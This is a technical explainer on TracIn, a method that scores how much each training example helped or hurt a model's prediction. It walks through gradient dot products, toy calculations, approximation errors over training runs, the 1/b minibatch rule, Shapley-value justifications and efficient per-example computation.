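# TracIn and checkpoint-summed gradient dot products for training-data attribution

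## What TracIn measures and the ideas it rests on

TracIn estimates how much each example in a machine-learning model's training data helped or hurt a particular prediction. Garima Pruthi, Frederick Liu, Satyen Kale and Mukund Sundararajan of Google proposed it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). It is a method of training-data attribution, the study of how a model's behaviour depends on its training data. TracIn gives each training example a signed number, so a person can sort the training set to find the examples that helped or hurt the prediction most.

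Liu and Pruthi (2021), in *TracIn*, a post on Google's research blog, illustrate this with an image classifier and a photograph that contains both a zucchini and a seatbelt, where the correct answer is "zucchini". Training images of zucchinis helped the model reach that answer, and training images of seatbelts hurt. An image labelled "sunglasses" also helped, though someone looking for pictures that resemble a zucchini would be unlikely to pick it. It has a seatbelt in it, and the model learned from its label that a visible seatbelt need not be the answer.

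### What happens in a training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and $w_t$ is the list of all its weights after $t$ training steps. The loss $\ell(w, z)$ measures how badly the model with weights $w$ does on an example $z$. For a classifier, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over the $n$ training examples.

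The gradient $\nabla\ell(w, z)$ is a list as long as $w$ itself. Each entry is the rate at which the loss on $z$ rises as one weight increases, so moving all the weights a little way against the gradient lowers the loss on $z$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats that move many times. In the simplest form each step uses a single example $z_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla\ell(w_t, z_t)$$

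The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the weights move. In practice, each training step almost always averages the gradients of a minibatch of $b$ examples. One pass through all $n$ examples is an epoch. Pruthi and her co-authors trained one of their image classifiers for 270 epochs on 50,000 pictures in batches of 1,000, or 13,500 steps. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which are usually all that remains from the middle of a run.

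### What the dot product of two gradients means

A gradient step on one training example changes the weights and therefore the loss on every other example, including the one whose prediction we want to explain. In the literature, that example is called the test example and written $z'$, though it doesn't have to come from a test set.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the loss on a test example $z'$ is (3, 1), and the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$ is (2, −1). At a learning rate of 0.01, a step on $z$ lowers the first weight by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.01, so the loss on $z'$ changes by about 3 × (−0.02) + 1 × 0.01 = −0.05. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives their dot product, 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and multiplying this by the learning rate gives the same decrease of about 0.05. A training example with gradient (−1,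 1) has a dot product of −2 with the test gradient, so a step on it raises the test loss by about 0.02. A training example with gradient (1, −3) has a dot product of zero, so a step on it leaves the test loss roughly unchanged.

The sign of the dot product shows whether a step on one example lowers or raises the loss on another. TracIn multiplies each dot product by the learning rate and sums the results over the steps that used the training example. In practice, people compute the dot products at saved checkpoints instead. Each term in the sum only estimates the change in loss, because a gradient is the slope at one point and the loss curves away from it. The estimate is good only for short steps.

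Two gradients can have a large dot product because they point the same way or because one of them is very long. Long gradients mostly come from examples that the model gets wrong or is unsure about. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that gradient lengths across a training set can differ by several orders of magnitude. The same few odd or wrongly predicted examples may then rank highest for many test examples, which explains little about any of them. Pruthi's team ran into this in their text and photograph demonstrations, and removed misclassified training examples from the lists before showing them.

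### Proponents, opponents and self-influence

Pruthi and colleagues call a training example with a positive score a proponent, because it lowered the test loss, and one with a negative score an opponent. Earlier authors used the terms "helpful" and "harmful". The neutral terms fit better when the test example is mislabeled, because a training example that lowers the test loss then pushes the model towards a mistake.

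Opponents are often more instructive than proponents. One test example in the 2020 paper was an encyclopedia entry on Manuel Azaña, a president of the Second Spanish Republic, which the model correctly classified as an office holder. Its three strongest opponents, all labeled "artist", were a Renaissance poet who was also a politician, a boy-band singer who had gone into politics, and a musician whose father was a politician. For a photograph of a chameleon, the opponents included an agama, a related lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit. Liu and Pruthi report that for the Google Assistant request "disable my alarm", made while an alarm was active, the top opponent was "disable my timer", also made while an alarm was active. They took this to mean that users mix up the two words.

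A training example's self-influence is its score on its own loss. The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, which cannot be negative, so TracIn makes every example its own proponent. High self-influence suggests that the model could not learn the example from the rest of the data, because its label is wrong or because nothing else looks like it. In the blog post, a picture of an oscilloscope trace with no instrument around it had high self-influence, while ordinary pictures of oscilloscopes, with their knobs and wires, had low self-influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd define memorization as an example's influence on itself, under any attribution method.

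### Two questions under one word

"Influence" can refer to two questions that are easily confused. The first is which training examples account for the change in a test example's loss during training, and in what shares. If the loss fell from 2.3 to 0.1, for example, the answer divides the drop of 2.2 among the training examples. The second, counterfactual question is what the loss would have been if a given example had never been in the training set. Answering it exactly requires retraining the model without that example, and the resulting change in the test loss is the leave-one-out effect.

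A shop owner might ask the same two questions about the staff. The till records show who rang up each sale, but not how much the shop would have lost if one assistant had stayed at home, since some customers would have bought from a colleague.

TracIn starts from an idealized measure that credits each training example with the drop in test loss at the steps that used it. These credits add up exactly to the total drop over training. Hammoudeh and Lowd contrast this with leave-one-out retraining and related methods, which define influence through a change to the training set. TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the model through training.

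Duplicates show most clearly that the two questions can have different answers. If a training set holds two copies of an image, deleting one barely changes the model, because it still learns from the other. The leave-one-out effect of each copy is therefore close to zero, even if the pair taught the model everything it knows about that picture. Pruthi and colleagues call the counterfactual inferior for this reason, which seems too strong. "Almost no effect" is the correct answer for someone deciding whether to drop a single record, though a poor one for someone who wants to know where a prediction came from. Accounting also has limits, because it credits an example with a drop in loss that other examples might have caused a few steps later, and it leaves out how an early step alters all the steps after it.

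The distinction is less clear for the checkpoint version, which scores every training example at every checkpoint, whether or not SGD used it nearby. Pruthi and colleagues offer a second reading of this sum, as the effect an example would have had if SGD had visited it at each of those checkpoints. On that reading, it makes sense to score examples that were never in the training set. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and classes trajectory methods such as TracIn as entirely counterfactual, in that they estimate the effect of giving an example extra weight for one small step and add up these effects along the run. Even so, the imagined change is an extra step on an example, which is very different from a whole training run without it.

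Researchers measure how much the choice of question matters by correlating one set of scores with another. The Pearson correlation, between −1 and 1, measures how closely pairs of numbers fall along a straight line. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the ranks of the numbers, so it measures only how similarly two lists order the same items. Pruthi and colleagues used Pearson's to check predicted changes in loss against actual ones. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, used Spearman's to compare influence scores with the results of retraining, which suits scores used to pick examples from the top or bottom of a list.

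Li and colleagues compared the questions themselves most directly. They used logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on small pictures of clothing because its training has a single best solution and they could compute the reference effects accurately. They ranked training examples by the effect of one extra gradient step, and again by the effect of giving the example slightly more weight and letting the model settle at its new optimum. The two rankings were nearly unrelated by a rank correlation similar to Spearman's, but rankings from one step and from five steps were close. The gap may be larger or smaller in a deep network, but the result contradicts the common assumption that when two attribution methods disagree, at least one must have approximated badly. Both may be accurate but measure different effects.

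### Where the method came from and why it spread

Two earlier methods, influence functions and SGD-influence, estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is how the result would change if a training example were removed. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics to modern machine learning. They estimate the effect from the final weights alone, using the loss's second derivatives and assuming that training has reached a minimum. SGD-influence, introduced in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019), drops that assumption and estimates the effect by retracing the steps of the training run. TracIn also follows the run, but it uses no second derivatives and instead estimates how much the steps taken on each training example changed the test loss during the run.

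That makes TracIn easy to set up. Pruthi and colleagues write that it needs only "the ability to work with gradients, checkpoints, and loss functions", which anyone who trains a neural network already has. Influence functions call for the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, with one row and one column per weight. For the small digit classifier in the 2020 paper, which has 240,000 weights, that matrix would have about 58 billion entries. Koh and Liang used methods that avoid writing the matrix out, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the calculation can still take several hours for a single test example and is often inaccurate in deep networks. TracIn also works on a partly trained model, since it doesn't require the weights to have settled. Pruthi and colleagues applied it to a classifier with 1.28 million training images, using three checkpoints and only the last layer's gradients.

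*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which applies data attribution to reinforcement learning, uses TracIn for much the same reasons, citing its "conceptual simplicity, relative efficiency, and widespread use". *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) still uses the checkpoint version as a comparison method on language data, with each gradient compressed to between 1,024 and 16,384 numbers. Deng and colleagues list data cleaning, data selection, data valuation and model diagnosis among the uses of the wider family of methods that track a training run.

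The main recurring computation is for new test examples, each of which needs its own gradient at every checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a full copy of the model's weights that must be saved during training.

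## The idealized trace and its first-order approximation

The idealized measure behind TracIn, called TracIn-Ideal, applies to training on one example at a time. Pruthi and colleagues credit the whole change in the test loss at step $t$ to that step's example, $z_t$, and add up the credits for each training example:

$$\text{TracIn-Ideal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\big]$$

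The sum runs over the steps that used $z$, which in ordinary training means one step per epoch. Each term is the test loss before the step minus the test loss after it, so a drop counts as positive. An example that SGD never picked scores zero. The score has the same units as the loss, so a score of 0.3 means that the steps on this example lowered the test loss by a net 0.3. The definition contains no gradient, so anyone who has the weights from before and after each step can compute the score from test losses alone.

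Consider a model with one weight $w$ and loss $\ell(w, z) = (w - z)^2/2$, where each example $z$ is a number and the loss is lowest when $w = z$. The gradient is $w - z$. Training starts at $w_0 = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 and uses A = 2, then B = 4. The test example is 3. The step on A moves the weight from 0 to 1 and reduces the test loss from 4.5 to 2. The step on B moves the weight from 1 to 2.5 and reduces the test loss from 2 to 0.125. TracIn-Ideal is therefore 2.5 for A and 1.875 for B. These values are shares of the total drop in this run, and skipping A would not have raised the final loss by 2.5.

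### Why the scores add up to the total drop

The two scores in the example sum to 4.375, which is exactly the fall in the test loss from 4.5 to 0.125. Pruthi and colleagues state the general result as Lemma 3.1, for a run that goes from $w_0$ to $w_T$. They don't write out a proof, but it takes one line:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracIn-Ideal}(z_i, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{t:\, z_t = z_i} \big[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z')\big] = \ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_T, z')$$

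The first equality inserts the definition. The second holds because every step used exactly one example, so summing over the examples and then over each example's steps counts every step once. The third holds because the sum telescopes. Written out, it is $\ell(w_0, z') - \ell(w_1, z') + \ell(w_1, z') - \ell(w_2, z') + \dots$, where every loss between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and so cancels.

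The proof needs only that each step belongs to one example. It holds even if the learning rate is large, whatever the shape of the loss, and even if the test loss ends higher than it began. Because the lemma is so general, it supports the method less than it may seem to. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the word "vacuously" to introduce its starting point, that the training set as a whole accounts for the whole change in loss. Other ways of dividing that change among the examples would also satisfy the lemma, including giving each example an equal share. TracIn-Ideal is informative because it assigns the whole effect of a step to the example used in it. This rule makes sense for plain SGD, where earlier steps affect a new one only through the current weights, but less sense with momentum, where each step also carries gradients from earlier examples.

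The rule also makes the scores depend on the order of training. If the toy run takes B first, the weight goes from 0 to 2 and the test loss drops by 4. The weight now equals A, so the step on A has a gradient of zero and changes nothing. B therefore scores 4 and A scores 0. Identical examples can also get different scores. If the run trains on two copies of A, the first copy scores 2.5 and the second 0.875. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that TracIn-Ideal will almost certainly give identical examples different scores, since they rarely appear in the same step, and that the scores can differ by several orders of magnitude. The scores correctly describe one particular run, in which the first copy did lower the loss more, but they are not fixed properties of the examples.

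### The analogy with the fundamental theorem of calculus

Pruthi and colleagues took the idea from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which states that the difference between a function's values at two points equals the integral of its slope between them. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) had applied the same theorem to neural network training a year earlier, dividing the change in loss among the weights to find out which weights contributed to learning and when. TracIn instead divides the change in loss among the training examples.

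With many weights the slope becomes the gradient and the way becomes a path through the space of weights. SGD jumps from one point to the next, and Pruthi and colleagues mention this in a footnote as a minor difference, since the theorem uses a continuous path. Joining the two points with a straight line repairs it. If $\delta_t = w_{t+1} - w_t$ is the update at step $t$, then

$$\ell(w_{t+1}, z') - \ell(w_t, z') = \int_0^1 \nabla\ell(w_t + \alpha\,\delta_t,\, z') \cdot \delta_t \, d\alpha$$

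Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the start of the step to 1 at its end. The equation is exact, as it would be for any other path between the same two points. In the toy run, the gradient of the test loss is −3 at the start of the step on A and −2 at the end. Its average over the step is −2.5, and the step has length 1, so the loss changes by −2.5.

TracIn replaces the test gradient along the line with its value at the starting point. In the step on A, it uses −3 for the whole distance instead of the average, −2.5, and estimates a drop of 3. In the step on B, the test gradient shrinks from −2 to −0.5 over a distance of 1.5. The average, −1.25, gives the true drop of 1.875, but TracIn uses the starting value, −2, and estimates 3 again.

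### From loss differences to gradient dot products

The first-order approximation is useful despite this error. TracIn-Ideal needs the test loss before and after every step, which requires either choosing the test examples before training or saving the weights at every step. The approximation also divides a minibatch step into one gradient term per example, which the difference in loss alone does not allow.

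The derivation begins with a Taylor expansion of the test loss around $w_t$, with $\delta_t$ again standing for the update. A Taylor expansion describes a function near a point by its value there, its slope, its curvature and so on:

$$\ell(w_t + \delta_t,\, z') = \ell(w_t, z') + \delta_t \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z') + O\big(\lVert \delta_t \rVert^2\big)$$

The last term stands for everything that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the step's length. For SGD with one example per step, the update is

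$$\delta_t = -\eta_t \nabla\ell(w_t, z_t)$$

Other optimizers move the weights by a different rule, and this line then changes. Insert the update into the expansion and bring the two losses to the same side:

$$\ell(w_t, z') - \ell(w_{t+1}, z') = \eta_t\, \nabla\ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z_t) + O(\eta_t^2)$$

The minus sign of the update has turned the change in loss into a drop. The update is proportional to the learning rate, so the remainder is of order $\eta_t^2$. Pruthi and colleagues drop it, on the grounds that training steps are typically small. What is left is an estimate of the drop at one step. Write $g_t$ for the training gradient $\nabla\ell(w_t, z)$ and $g'_t$ for the test gradient $\nabla\ell(w_t, z')$. Summing the estimate over the steps that used $z$ gives TracIn:

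$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\; g'_t \cdot g_t$$

For A, the test gradient is 0 − 3 = −3 and the training gradient is 0 − 2 = −2, so TracIn is 0.5 × 6 = 3. For B, the gradients are −2 and −3, and TracIn is again 3.

| Step | Weight | Test loss | TracIn-Ideal | TracIn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2 | 0 to 1 | 4.5 to 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| B = 4 | 1 to 2.5 | 2 to 0.125 | 1.875 | 3 | 1.125 |
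| Both | 0 to 2.5 | 4.5 to 0.125 | 4.375 | 6 | 1.625 |

TracIn overstates the total drop by 37% and gives A and B the same score, although A contributed more to it. Lemma 3.1 no longer holds exactly under the approximation.

### What the approximation leaves out

The largest part of what TracIn drops is the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, half the update times the curvature of the test loss times the update:

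$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_{t+1} - w_t)^\top H_t\,(w_{t+1} - w_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_t^2\, \nabla\ell(w_t, z_t)^\top H_t\, \nabla\ell(w_t, z_t)$$

$H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on $z'$ at $w_t$, the matrix of its second derivatives. It describes how fast the test gradient changes as the weights move. In the toy model it is 1, so the dropped term is half the square of the step, which is 0.5 × 1² = 0.5 for A and 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125 for B. These match the differences in the table exactly, because a quadratic loss has no terms beyond second order. For other losses the exact remainder has the same form, with an average of the Hessian along the step in place of $H_t$. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) write out this remainder and measure it in language models in *A Step Towards Forgetting*.

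Whether the dropped term matters depends on its size next to the term that TracIn keeps. With the subscripts left off the two gradients, the ratio of the dropped term to the kept one is

$$\frac{\eta_t}{2} \cdot \frac{g^\top H_t\, g}{g' \cdot g}$$

In the toy run this is 1/6 for A and 3/8 for B, and it shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. With a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5, TracIn gives A a score of 0.3 against a true drop of 0.295, so the overestimate falls from 20% to less than 2%.

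The ratio also depends on the training example. Doubling the length of the training gradient doubles the kept term and quadruples the dropped one, so the approximation is worst for examples with long gradients, which are mostly those the model gets wrong. When the training and test gradients are nearly perpendicular, the kept term is close to zero, and the curvature determines whether the step lowers or raises the test loss.

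Suppose the toy run continues with a third step, on C = 5. The weight is 2.5, the test gradient is −0.5 and the training gradient is −2.5, so TracIn scores C at 0.625, which makes it a proponent. But the step moves the weight past 3, to 3.75, and the test loss rises from 0.125 to 0.281. TracIn-Ideal therefore scores C at −0.156, which makes it an opponent.

Where the test loss curves upwards along a step, the first-order approximation makes TracIn overstate how much proponents lowered the loss and understate how much opponents raised it. The error reverses where the loss curves downwards, but the measurements below suggest that upward curvature dominates over a whole run.

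### The check on MNIST

Pruthi and colleagues tested the approximation on their classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With 240,000 weights, it was small enough for them to compute the estimate from the full gradients at every training step. For each of 100 random test examples, they compared the actual change in test loss at each update with the first-order estimate. The Pearson correlation over all these pairs was 0.978, which they call "sufficiently high".

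This is good evidence that the estimate follows the real step-to-step changes in a small network. It doesn't show how large the errors are, because the Pearson correlation ignores constant factors. If every estimate were exactly three times the real change, the correlation would still be 1. The correlation also gives most weight to the largest changes, which in most runs come early, when the loss is falling fast, so it could be high even if the estimate did badly on the many small changes later.

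The accuracy of the first-order approximation also depends on step length. Pruthi and colleagues write that in the MNIST experiments they picked lower learning rates and larger batches because the model sometimes failed to converge and the influence scores were noisy. A lower rate shortens each step, and a larger batch averages out much of the gradient noise, so both would favour a first-order approximation. But the remark follows a sentence about the estimator they built for influence functions, the rival method, so it may describe fitting that estimator rather than training the classifier. They give neither the learning rate nor the batch size for MNIST, so readers lack the step length they would need to apply the 0.978 figure to another model.

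### Single steps in language models

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, did report learning rates. They worked with the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model. For a given batch they drew 20 random subsets, worked out how a plain gradient step on each subset alone would change the loss on a validation example, and compared the result with the first-order estimate. The typical error was under 5% of the real change at a learning rate of 0.001 and under 10% at 0.0001. Adding the second-order term brought the errors under 2% and 4%. (Wang and colleagues call the first-order sum "TracIN-Ideal", the name that Pruthi and colleagues gave to the exact loss differences.)

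The error should shrink with the learning rate, but here it grew as the rate fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to numerical error, which becomes a large fraction of the real change in loss when that change is very small. They also discarded a fifth of the measurements as outliers, to remove cases where the real change was close to zero. The sign of the estimate is least certain in those cases, so the percentages describe the steps that noticeably changed the loss.

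The steps in this test were also small. The model was trained with AdamW, which rescales every entry of the gradient and usually moves the weights much further per step than plain gradient descent at the same nominal learning rate.

Ruscio and colleagues measured actual optimizer steps. They trained small language models to classify sentiment, then trained them on a second task, sorting news by topic, and tracked the loss on the first task. For a sample of updates, they computed the exact change in that loss by integrating along the step, as in the equation above. In two of the model families, Pythia and SmolLM2, 19 of the sampled updates raised the old loss by more than 0.05 nats, the unit of loss under natural logarithms. In 17 of these, the remainder accounted for less than a quarter of the rise, and the slope at the start of the step accounted for the rest. In the other two, the remainder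 accounted for about 30% and 50%. The slope had the correct sign in all 19.

A separate experiment with the OLMo model did produce a reversal. Based on the slope at the start of one update, the old loss should have fallen by 0.130 nats, but it rose by 0.288. The same thing happened in the toy model's step on C, except that Adam's update in OLMo also contained momentum from earlier steps.

### How the errors add up over a run

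A TracIn score is a sum over many steps, so small errors that share a sign accumulate. To measure this, Lan and colleagues added up the first-order estimates over whole training runs and compared the totals with the real change in training loss. The estimates "consistently and severely" overstated the drop in loss in every network they tried.

For a small digit classifier trained with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.5, the first-order total was more than 40 times the real drop in loss. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.05, it was 2.7 times the real drop. For a ResNet, a larger image classifier, trained with momentum at a learning rate of 0.1, it was almost 13 times. In the second case the average error per step was only 0.0046, on a loss that typically starts near 2.3 for ten classes, but the errors did not cancel. The two digit runs differ in momentum as well as learning rate, so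 comparing them does not isolate the effect of longer steps.

These figures concern the average loss over the training set, while TracIn explains the loss on one example. The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. So if we treat each training example in turn as the test example and add up the TracIn scores of all training examples for it, the average of these sums is Lan's first-order total for plain SGD. In the run with the learning rate of 0.5, the scores for a typical example would therefore add up to many times the drop in loss they are supposed to divide among the training examples.

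Single examples can still differ from the average. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), which splits changes in loss by data point and by direction in weight space, found that the second-order term had little impact at the level of single data points. Its explanation is that the directions in which the overall loss curves most sharply need not be the sharpest for any one example. The second-order term may well be small for many test examples, but it can't be small for all of them in a run like Lan's, since the overall curvature term is the average of the per-example ones.

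Ruscio and colleagues found the same drift over a shorter stretch. They replayed 13 fine-tuning runs of 128 updates each and tracked the part of the old task's loss that rises when the model stops giving any of the old answers. In all 13 runs, the actual rise exceeded the sum of the first-order estimates. In one run, the estimates summed to a fall of 0.464 nats, but the loss rose by 0.136 nats.

A known feature of gradient descent would explain overestimates as large as Lan's. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), training at a fixed learning rate $\eta$ raises the sharpness, which is the curvature of the training loss in the direction where it curves most, until it reaches $2/\eta$. From then on, the loss rises and falls from step to step but keeps decreasing over longer periods. At that threshold, the first-order and second-order terms for a step along the sharpest direction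 are equal in size and cancel.

The toy model reaches the threshold at a learning rate of 2, because its curvature is 1. If the training and test examples are both the number 3, the first step moves the weight from 0 to 6 and leaves the test loss at 4.5. TracIn gives this step a score of 2 × 9 = 18. The next step returns the weight to 0 and adds another 18, so the total score keeps growing as training continues, while the test loss stays at 4.5.

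This weakens the argument that steps are small enough for the $\eta_t^2$ term not to matter. The argument treats the curvature as fixed, but at a lower learning rate the threshold $2/\eta$ is higher, so the sharpness has further to rise. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) compared real training with training on a quadratic approximation of the loss. The two stayed close until the sharpness reached the threshold. Then training on the approximation quickly diverged, while the real loss kept falling.

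Neither finding fully applies to TracIn. The comparison ran each approximation for many steps from one starting point, whereas TracIn makes a new approximation at every step. The threshold also applies to gradient descent on the full training set, and SGD on small batches does not necessarily reach it.

The overstatement grows with the length of the training gradient and with the curvature at the time of the step, so it can change the ranking of training examples, which is what people mostly use TracIn for. There are two ways to measure the overstatement in a particular run. Pruthi and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate with the real change in test loss at individual steps, as they did on MNIST. The other way is to compare the sum of the TracIn scores for a test example with the total drop in its loss. Lemma 3.1 implies that the two should be roughly equal over a full run that trains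 on one example at a time, but in the toy run the scores add up to 6 and the loss drops by 4.375.

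## Dividing a minibatch step and computing the sum during training

TracIn-Ideal credits the change in test loss at each step to the one example used in that step. A minibatch step uses $b$ examples but produces only one change in test loss. Suppose the toy run trains on A and B together, starting from $w = 0$ with the same learning rate of 0.5. Their gradients, −2 and −4, average to −3, so the weight moves to 1.5 and the test loss falls from 4.5 to 1.125. The two test losses alone don't determine how much of this 3.375 drop came from A. Pruthi and colleagues leave TracIn-Ideal undefined for minibatches because they see "no obvious way to redistribute the loss change" among the examples in the batch.

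### The 1/b rule

The first-order approximation can be divided, because the gradient of a batch is an average of its members' gradients. For a batch $B_t$ the update is

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = -\frac{\eta_t}{b} \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla\ell(w_t, z)$$

Put into the Taylor expansion, this turns the estimated drop into a sum with one dot product per member. Pruthi and colleagues give each member its own term, and add up the terms over all the steps whose batch contained the example. If $g_t$ is again the gradient on the training example and $g'_t$ the gradient on the test example, the score is

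$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; g'_t \cdot g_t$$

In the toy batch the test gradient is −3, so A's share is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and B's is 0.25 × 12 = 3. They sum to 4.5, a third more than the true drop.

If the batch size is constant, the factor $1/b$ scales every score equally and does not affect the ranking. It matters when someone compares the scores with the actual drop in loss, or when the batch size changes during training. The MNIST check compared the estimate for a whole batch with the actual change in loss, so it supports the total for each step but does not test how the rule divides that total among the examples in the batch.

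### A justification from game theory

Wang and colleagues later gave a reason for the split in their method, In-Run Data Shapley, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If the players join one at a time, each player's share is the amount by which the payoff rises when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole payoff, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, and the shares from two games add up when the games are combined.

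Here the players are the members of the batch, and the payoff $U(S)$ of a group $S$ is the drop in test loss from a step that uses only that group's gradients. (Wang and colleagues write the payoff with the opposite sign and fold $1/b$ into the learning rate.) Under the first-order approximation, the payoff is a plain sum:

$$U(S) \approx \frac{\eta_t}{b} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla\ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z)$$

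Each example in the minibatch adds the same amount whichever examples joined before it, so its average over all orders is that amount, which is its TracIn share. By the last of the four conditions, these shares can then be summed over the steps of the run.

The argument depends on how one defines a step when some examples are missing from the batch. Wang and colleagues keep the factor $\eta_t/b$ fixed, so removing examples shortens the step. A training program given a smaller batch would instead average over the examples in it. Under that definition, the first-order payoffs in the toy batch are 3 for A alone, 6 for B alone and 4.5 for both, and the Shapley values become 0.75 and 3.75 instead of 1.5 and 3. The $1/b$ rule is the fair division only if the step still divides by the original $b$ when examples are missing.

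Each step of this game also starts from the weights that the full run reached. A model trained only on a subset of the data would have moved to different weights after the first step, so the sum of the subset's payoffs over all steps does not predict the result of retraining on it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe that sum as the loss change if training had used only the subset.

### Interactions within the batch

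Without the first-order approximation, members of a batch affect each other's contributions. In the toy batch, a step on A's gradient alone moves the weight to 0.5 and lowers the test loss by 1.375, and a step on B's alone moves it to 1 and lowers the loss by 2.5. These drops add up to 3.875, but the joint step lowers the loss by only 3.375 because their effects overlap. The Shapley value splits the overlap of 0.5 equally between A and B.

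| Member | First-order share | Drop from its gradient alone | Share of overlap | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2 | 1.5 | 1.375 | −0.25 | 1.125 |
| B = 4 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| Both | 4.5 | 3.875 | −0.5 | 3.375 |

The exact values add up to the true drop in test loss, and with a batch of one they reduce to TracIn-Ideal. They therefore provide the minibatch definition that Pruthi and colleagues lacked. However, they require too much computation, because a batch of 16 has 65,536 possible groups, and each would need its own trial update and test loss.

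Wang and colleagues avoid the enumeration by keeping the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, for which the average over all orders has a closed form. With the sign used here, a member's share of one step is

$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla\ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z) \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2b^2}\, \nabla\ell(w_t, z)^\top H_t \sum_{z_j \in B_t} \nabla\ell(w_t, z_j)$$

The sum on the right includes $z$ itself, and that term corrects for the curvature along $z$'s own gradient. The other terms are interactions between $z$ and the rest of the minibatch. When two examples move the weights in the same direction and the test loss curves upwards in that direction, both get less credit. For A, the correction is 0.03125 × (−2) × (−6) = 0.375, which reduces its share from 1.5 to 1.125. The formula is exact in the toy model because the loss is quadratic.

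Wang and colleagues argue that this second-order term lowers the score of an example with many near-copies in the training set. But the term sums only over the current batch, so it misses copies in other batches. Their experiments suggest that its effect is small in language-model training. They trained GPT-2 in batches of 16 and ranked about 320,000 training passages by their contribution to a rewritten version of one of them. After a heavy paraphrase, the original passage ranked 32.3 on average with first-order scores and 32 with second-order scores. When the rewritten version was a new text on a similar topic, the original's average ranks were 145.6 and 141.6.

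### Computing the dot products in one backward pass

The formula needs a separate gradient for each training example, but ordinary training computes only the combined gradient for the batch. It uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to compute gradients and processes the whole batch at once. Running backpropagation on one example at a time would take $b$ passes per batch and lose the speed of parallel processing.

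Wang and colleagues found a way to get the dot products without the gradients, which they call the "ghost dot-product". It uses the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. On the way back, backpropagation computes an error signal $e$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for $W$ is the outer product $e a^\top$, a table in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $e_i a_j$. For two examples, the dot product of these tables factors into two small ones:

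$$(e_1 a_1^\top) \cdot (e_2 a_2^\top) = (e_1 \cdot e_2)\,(a_1 \cdot a_2)$$

Suppose a training example has $a_1 = (1, 2)$ and $e_1 = (3, 1)$, and the test example has $a_2 = (2, 1)$ and $e_2 = (1, -1)$. The training gradient then has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), and the test gradient has rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives 6 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 8. Multiplying the dot products $e_1 \cdot e_2$ and $a_1 \cdot a_2$ also gives 2 × 4 = 8. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this shortcut replaces a million multiplications with about 2,000.

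At each training step the program then does the following:

1. It adds the test example to the batch and runs the model forward, keeping each layer's inputs, as training does anyway.
2. It runs one backward pass from the sum of all the losses. Each example's loss depends only on its own outputs, so the error signals come out separately for each example.
3. At every layer it multiplies the two small dot products between the test example and each training example, and adds the results over the layers.
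4. It multiplies each total by $\eta_t/b$ and adds it to that training example's running score.
5. It builds the weight update from the stored inputs and error signals of the training examples only, so the test example has no effect on the model.

The second-order term needs one more backward pass. The product of $H_t$ and the batch's summed gradient is the same for every example in the batch, so the program computes it once per step.

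The factored route takes more computation on text. A language model applies each layer at every token, or piece of text, so a sequence's gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, and the dot product of two sequences' gradients covers every pair of tokens. In *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution in large language models, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared this route with building the full gradients. On a model with 410 million weights, building the full gradients took 16–50% longer than the library's automatic choice between the two routes for sequences of 32 to 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the factored route was about 17% slower than building the full gradients.

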